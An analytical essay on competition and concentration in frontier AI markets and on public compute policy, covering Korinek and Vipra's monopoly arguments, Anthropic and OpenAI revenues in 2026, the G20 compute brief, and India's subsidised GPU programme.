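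A market tips when one firm's lead starts to reinforce itself. Korinek and Vipra considered four forces that had tipped platform markets. Economies of scale were at least as large in AI as in those markets, and users were just as reluctant to switch. But network effects were much weaker, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. The fourth force, data from users, helps improve a model but isn't the main source of its quality.

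The economist Joshua Gans refined the last point in a 2024 paper that Korinek and Vipra discuss, showing that learning from user data can favour the firm that is behind. If each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, a leader with a huge stock gains little from more, while a follower improves quickly. This is a good answer to the claim that data alone creates monopolies, and it also bears on Vipra's 2021 account of data loops, but it does not address the cost of training.

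They added to these forces an "intelligence feedback loop", which platforms never had. A lab whose models are better than its rivals' can use them to write code and do research, and so build its next model faster. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader pulls further ahead with each new model. To counter this, they proposed requiring labs to share research results and giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' best tools.

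The other route to concentration is vertical integration. Besides removing the double markup described earlier, integration can solve the hold-up problem. A lab that has designed its software around one supplier's chips has little bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal, and common ownership removes that conflict. But the integrated firm may also cut rivals off from an input or from customers, which is called foreclosure. Korinek and Vipra thought that Microsoft, which was developing its own models, could use its exclusive cloud contract to "strangle" OpenAI. Microsoft gave up the exclusivity two months later.

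They also worried about data and distribution. Google could train on YouTube videos and Meta on Instagram posts while restricting what rivals collected. Google and Microsoft could also put their models into office software that millions of people already used.

Korinek and Vipra were lukewarm about the European Union's rules. They thought the AI Act's transparency requirements might help newcomers understand established models, but its paperwork would burden small firms most. The Digital Markets Act was suited to regulating large model providers, except that a company had to meet the criteria for three years before designation, which is a long time in AI. The Commission's preliminary view of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services suggests that it can act even when a company doesn't meet the usual thresholds, though it has not yet tried this with a model maker.

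Despite this evidence of competition, the final version of the paper gives natural monopoly more prominence. The November 2024 abstract mentions only a possible tendency towards "greater market concentration". The abstract of the journal version, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), adds "and natural monopolies".

### The market in late 2026

So far no firm has a monopoly. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models the same score and calls the frontier "a two-horse race". By that count, fewer firms are at the frontier than in 2024, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each topped the LMSYS leaderboard at some point and xAI was close behind.

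In 2023, Vipra and Korinek allowed for "a small number" of leading producers, so the existence of two close rivals is consistent with their view. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that one firm's lower average cost will drive out the rest.

Revenue has spread out too. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, including those sold through Microsoft, took 69% of spending on generative AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion in late July, in a market approaching $200 billion a year, so the two firms together have about half. The comparison with 2023 is rough, because OpenAI's figure leaves out much of what Microsoft earns from OpenAI's models. It is clearer that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI. Anthropic's annualised revenue was only $1 billion at the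 start of 2025, so OpenAI's first-mover advantage and its users' inertia evidently weren't enough to keep it in front.

By the end of October Anthropic had reached $81 billion, which Parekh set against about $70 billion for OpenAI.

One reason several firms have survived is that the market grew about as fast as the cost of entering it, or faster. Korinek and Vipra had left open which would grow faster. In 2023 customers spent about $3 billion on generative AI, 23 times the cost of the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra, which was about $130 million. In his 2024 talk, Korinek extrapolated the trend in training costs to $10 billion per model in 2026. A $200 billion market is 20 times that. The $10 billion is probably too high, since Anthropic's entire compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, by Tully's account. If so, the market can support more large labs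 than it could in 2023. But the same extrapolation reaches $1 trillion per model by 2030, and the market would have to reach $20 trillion to keep pace.

Anthropic's accounts show the economies of scale that Vipra and Korinek described. It earned about 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating margin in the first half of 2026 was 10%. The market, at least for the best models, is no longer in Bertrand competition. OpenAI was still making large losses in 2025, when it took in $13 billion against costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats these OpenAI figures as reported rather than filed.

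Large computing commitments have also made entry more expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, at $900.9 billion. An earlier filing listed $630 billion of contracts, 70% of which, by value, Anthropic could not cancel. Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time. A better model can therefore win customers quickly, but serving them at that scale requires enormous commitments first. This makes it very hard for a new firm to enter the market, even though the few firms already there can easily compete for each other's customers.

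The 2023 forecast was right about models behind the frontier. By November 2024 Meta was giving away a Llama model that outperformed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra observed that competition had pushed Llama's price to zero. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now come from Chinese labs and are some months behind the leaders. A company that can wait a few months therefore has many cheap alternatives, which limits what the leaders can charge for all but the hardest work.

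The feedback loop, in which labs use AI to improve AI, is the mechanism in the argument that could still produce a monopoly. Mowshowitz describes it as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. Its rivals are attempting the same thing, and on Parekh's scores neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet pulled away from the other. However, those scores cover only released models, while the loop runs on models the labs use internally, which outsiders cannot rank.

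## 2024 to 2026: public compute and countries that have little of their own

A country without a frontier lab has to buy its most capable AI from abroad. Vipra and Korinek warned in their 2023 Brookings paper that countries that build frontier models would gain an advantage in trade. One response is public compute. The United States was planning the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers access to computing power. Vipra and Myers West pointed out, also in 2023, that if NAIRR bought that access from the dominant cloud providers, a programme meant to spread compute would also enrich the companies that already controlled it.

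### Where the compute is

Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins mapped the locations of the large cloud companies' AI chips in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). Countries in the "Compute North" host chips suited to training, those in the "Compute South" host chips better suited to inference, and "Compute Deserts" host neither. The map covers only public clouds, so it leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers. It also doesn't show who owns the chips, so a data centre in the Compute South may belong to an American company.

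The United States already leads in data centre capacity, and it had about 75% of the capacity under construction in September 2025, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. India produces roughly a fifth of the world's data but has about 3% of global data centre capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres but only 0.2% of its computing power, according to a speaker quoted in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*.

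Energy and state support alone don't close such a gap. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips are fewer and less energy-efficient than Nvidia's, and most countries have no chip company comparable to Huawei.

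### The 2024 proposal to the G20

In June 2024 Vipra and co-authors from Brazil, South Africa, India and Britain wrote a policy brief on the problem for the G20, a group of large economies that Brazil chaired that year. T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks advising the G20, published the brief, "Governing Computational Infrastructure for Strong and Just AI Economies".

According to the brief, poorer countries risk falling far behind if they don't invest in compute, but investing takes money from health and education for a technology that may not pay off. Meanwhile, a few companies and governments decide how AI develops, and everyone else lives with the results. Universities in rich countries are also short of compute. The largest academic model had used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industrial one.

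Vipra and her co-authors wanted G20 governments to make three commitments, the first of which was to develop "open compute paradigms". Governments would fund open-source software for programming chips, encourage open protocols for cloud services, and use competition policy to separate compute software from hardware. Countries that could not afford their own facilities would share regional ones. Speakers at a Duke University discussion thought sharing might be technically feasible but asked who would set priorities and schedule access when demand exceeded supply.

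The second commitment was not to use remote controls on chips without international consensus. Some politicians and policy researchers had suggested or examined mechanisms inside AI chips that would let a government remotely monitor or shut down computing clusters. According to the brief, a foreign government could then disable another country's AI systems, every region would have a reason to build its own supply chain, and states would gain too much control over individuals' computing. The brief makes an exception for narrow agreements, for example on autonomous weapons, where remote checks might build trust.

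However, some countries might get more chips with remote checks than without them, because an exporter that can verify where a chip is has less reason to refuse to sell it. *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026) describes a blunter method that the Biden administration tried in January 2025, when its rules capped chip imports for every country outside a group of 18. India was not in the group. The Trump administration dropped the rules, though there is still a dispute over whether it did so properly.

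Under the third commitment, on energy and water, governments would commission a global study of AI's environmental impact, compensate communities affected by data centres, limit what very large data centres can use, and explore smaller models for specific tasks.

Much of this depends on the United States, which is home to Nvidia and the largest cloud companies and would give up the most by renouncing remote controls. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, isn't a G20 member. The open software and regional facilities are more practical because a group of willing countries could start on them without American consent.

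The brief answers two objections. The first is that regulation would stifle innovation. The brief replies that competition would encourage innovation outside the largest technology companies, and that the industry itself doubted whether bigger models were still worth the cost. The point about bigger models looks weaker now, since the leading labs have kept adding compute and their models have kept getting much better. The second objection is that cheap compute would help people misuse AI. The brief replies that concentrated supply doesn't prevent misuse and only makes beneficial uses more expensive. This reply is hard to reconcile with Vipra's own remark in 2023 that compute was a more concrete thing to regulate than data, since one reason it is concrete is that so few companies supply it.

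### What governments already do

Vipra then studied existing programmes with Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies data and AI. They reported early findings in *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), which compares China, the European Union, France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used desk research, interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, and two roundtables.

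They found five ways of providing compute. A government can own and run the machines itself, fund an independent body to do so, partner with companies, pay private firms to provide the service, or give users money or vouchers to spend with commercial suppliers. Most programmes mix these. Private partners bring expertise, but the government gives up some control over what its money achieves.

Governments also have to decide what hardware to offer. Most researchers and start-ups need only a small cluster of GPUs, along with software and people who can help them use it, though news coverage focuses on enormous machines. Eligibility can depend on nationality, size, legal status or scientific merit, and academics remain the main users. The most common conditions on use are that users publish their results or adopt particular licences, and governments rarely ask for a share of the profits.

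The full report followed in February 2025, with the same two lead authors. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, sorted the programmes into four families:

| Family | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose public machines | US Department of Energy supercomputers | May spread money too thinly; hard to specify well |
| Public machines built for AI | Britain's AI Research Resource | May entrench dominant chip suppliers |
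| Networks of smaller facilities | China's municipal data centres | Unproven at very large scale |
| Subsidies for commercial compute | India's IndiaAI Mission | May simply subsidise incumbents |

Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer runs entirely on conventional processors, which suit scientific simulation but not AI, and some now regard it as the wrong choice. But a government that buys only AI hardware also has fewer suppliers to choose from and less bargaining power, and it may neglect the simulations that produce training data for scientific AI models. Britain has also struggled to commit to its plans. In 2024 it shelved an exascale supercomputer estimated at £900 million, then promised a long-term compute plan a few months later.

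In the NAIRR pilot, the federal government put in $30 million and private companies contributed $80 million, often as cloud credits or equipment. At that stage the companies were subsidising the programme more than it was subsidising them, contrary to the fear in the 2023 AI Now report. But free credits also let a supplier train researchers on its own systems, which they may need to pay for when the credits run out.

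Davies and Vipra made 12 recommendations. Several are meant to stop private companies from capturing the value of public spending: independent boards to resist lobbying, conditions on users, and purchasing that gives smaller suppliers a chance. They did not think public compute could fix a concentrated market by itself, so they also returned to ideas from the AI Now report, including access to CUDA on fair terms and possible limits on vertical integration.

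Their environmental recommendations would require suppliers and users to report and reduce their energy and water use. Ireland is a warning, since data centres already used 21% of its electricity in 2023. The report wrongly presents Microsoft's water use of 7.8 million cubic metres a year as similar to the volume of Loch Ness, which is 7.4 cubic kilometres, or nearly a thousand times as much.

### India's GPU programme

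India first planned a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs with a private partner, then decided to subsidise access to other companies' chips instead. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, of which 45.7 billion rupees was for compute. (Both Ada Lovelace texts convert the compute budget to £417,000. It should be about £417 million.)

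Companies bid to supply each type of chip at an hourly price, and the lowest bid sets the rate. The government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill, ministers told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, in March 2025. The average rate after the early rounds was about 115 rupees an hour, so a user with the full subsidy would pay about 69. IANS (2026) reported a subsidised price of around 65 rupees, less than a dollar. Nvidia's H100 costs more than the average chip, with a subsidised price of 92 rupees in July 2025 according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*.

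The programme had more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026). Its original target was 10,000. By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU hours. In March, when there were 190 projects, government bodies ran 78 of them, start-ups and small firms 76, and academics, students and early-stage researchers 36, according to IANS. Government bodies were therefore the largest group of users, whereas Davies and Vipra had found mostly academic users elsewhere.

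The government has also selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models. One of the companies, Sarvam AI, has released a model with 105 billion parameters. Applicants keep the intellectual property, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The public may still get some return, because Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported a plan for the government to take a small stake in Sarvam in exchange for subsidised compute. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Davies and Vipra had said governments rarely used this kind of arrangement.

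### Does it reduce dependence?

The programme's 14 or 15 suppliers include Tata Communications, Yotta and Jio Platforms, the Reliance company whose deal with Facebook worried Vipra in 2021. Rental income from the compute therefore now goes first to Indian companies rather than to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The programme has changed much less about who makes the chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) says the first round brought in 18,693 GPUs, 77% of them Nvidia H100s (12,896) or newer H200s (1,480). Other chips in the programme come from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, which gives India some choice of designer, but these companies also rely heavily on TSMC. NeGD, a government body, acknowledges in *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* that GPUs are "primarily manufactured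 in one country".

People whom Davies and Vipra interviewed had described this outcome in general terms, saying that a government can end up subsidising deals between large domestic companies and large foreign chip suppliers. The description only partly fits India's subsidy, which also reaches small users, but it matches the supply side well, especially since the entry requirements favoured established firms.

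Bhandari argues that India should build something other countries need. India's chip factories won't replace Nvidia's suppliers soon, since Tata's planned plant in Gujarat will make chips at 28 to 110 nanometres, far behind the most advanced ones. Bhandari suggests advanced packaging instead, which places memory and processors close together and has become essential for AI chips. But a country that assembles chips doesn't necessarily capture much of their value, as Vipra wrote in a 2025 essay on India's semiconductor plans. Advanced packaging may be an exception, because it is harder and scarcer than ordinary assembly.

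### The case against public compute

The simplest objection is scale. India's multi-year compute budget is roughly a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone. No programme of this size can produce a rival at the frontier. Davies and Vipra would presumably reply that most users don't need a frontier model, and that even a few GPUs can transform what a small company can do. This is a poor defence of a programme that promises technological sovereignty, though it would be a good one for a research programme.

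Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects that chips age quickly and that the cost of a given level of AI capability keeps falling whether or not India spends anything. Sahdev would rather fund data, above all in India's many languages, which no foreign company will collect just because chips get cheaper. This is persuasive for a country that can wait for today's capabilities to get cheaper, but less so for a start-up that needs chips now. An investor quoted in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) said that losing a quarter to a late delivery hurts far more than using a chip a generation old.

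India's most awkward problem is demand. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was therefore likely to encourage its suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. Two weeks later the same newspaper reported that Indian companies were waiting three or four months for GPUs. These reports can both be true, because several of the waiting companies wanted to buy chips and install them in their own systems. Rented chips don't help a robotics firm that needs a card inside its machine. The programme also requires approval, which commercial customers don't need. Still, a shortage alongside idle capacity suggests that the programme has bought some of the wrong kind of capacity or made it too hard to use.

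The government's remedy is to promise suppliers more money. It plans to buy five years of computing time in advance in a new round for 10,000 GPUs, then pass it on to users as they apply. At the earlier average of 115 rupees an hour, running those chips continuously for five years would cost about 50 billion rupees before any payments from users, more than the mission's entire original compute budget. Davies and Vipra had argued that one advantage of subsidies was that private companies kept some of the risk. Under the new terms, the public would carry much more of the risk that nobody wants the chips or that they are obsolete by the fourth year.

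The best argument for having chips in India anyway is that they insure against losing access to foreign models. Bhandari points out that when Anthropic gave about 40 organisations early access to its Mythos model in April 2026, none were Indian. Two months later the US government ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to another model, Fable 5, for what turned out to be almost three weeks. Chips already in India could keep running open-weight models through a much longer interruption, as long as nobody abroad could switch the chips off.
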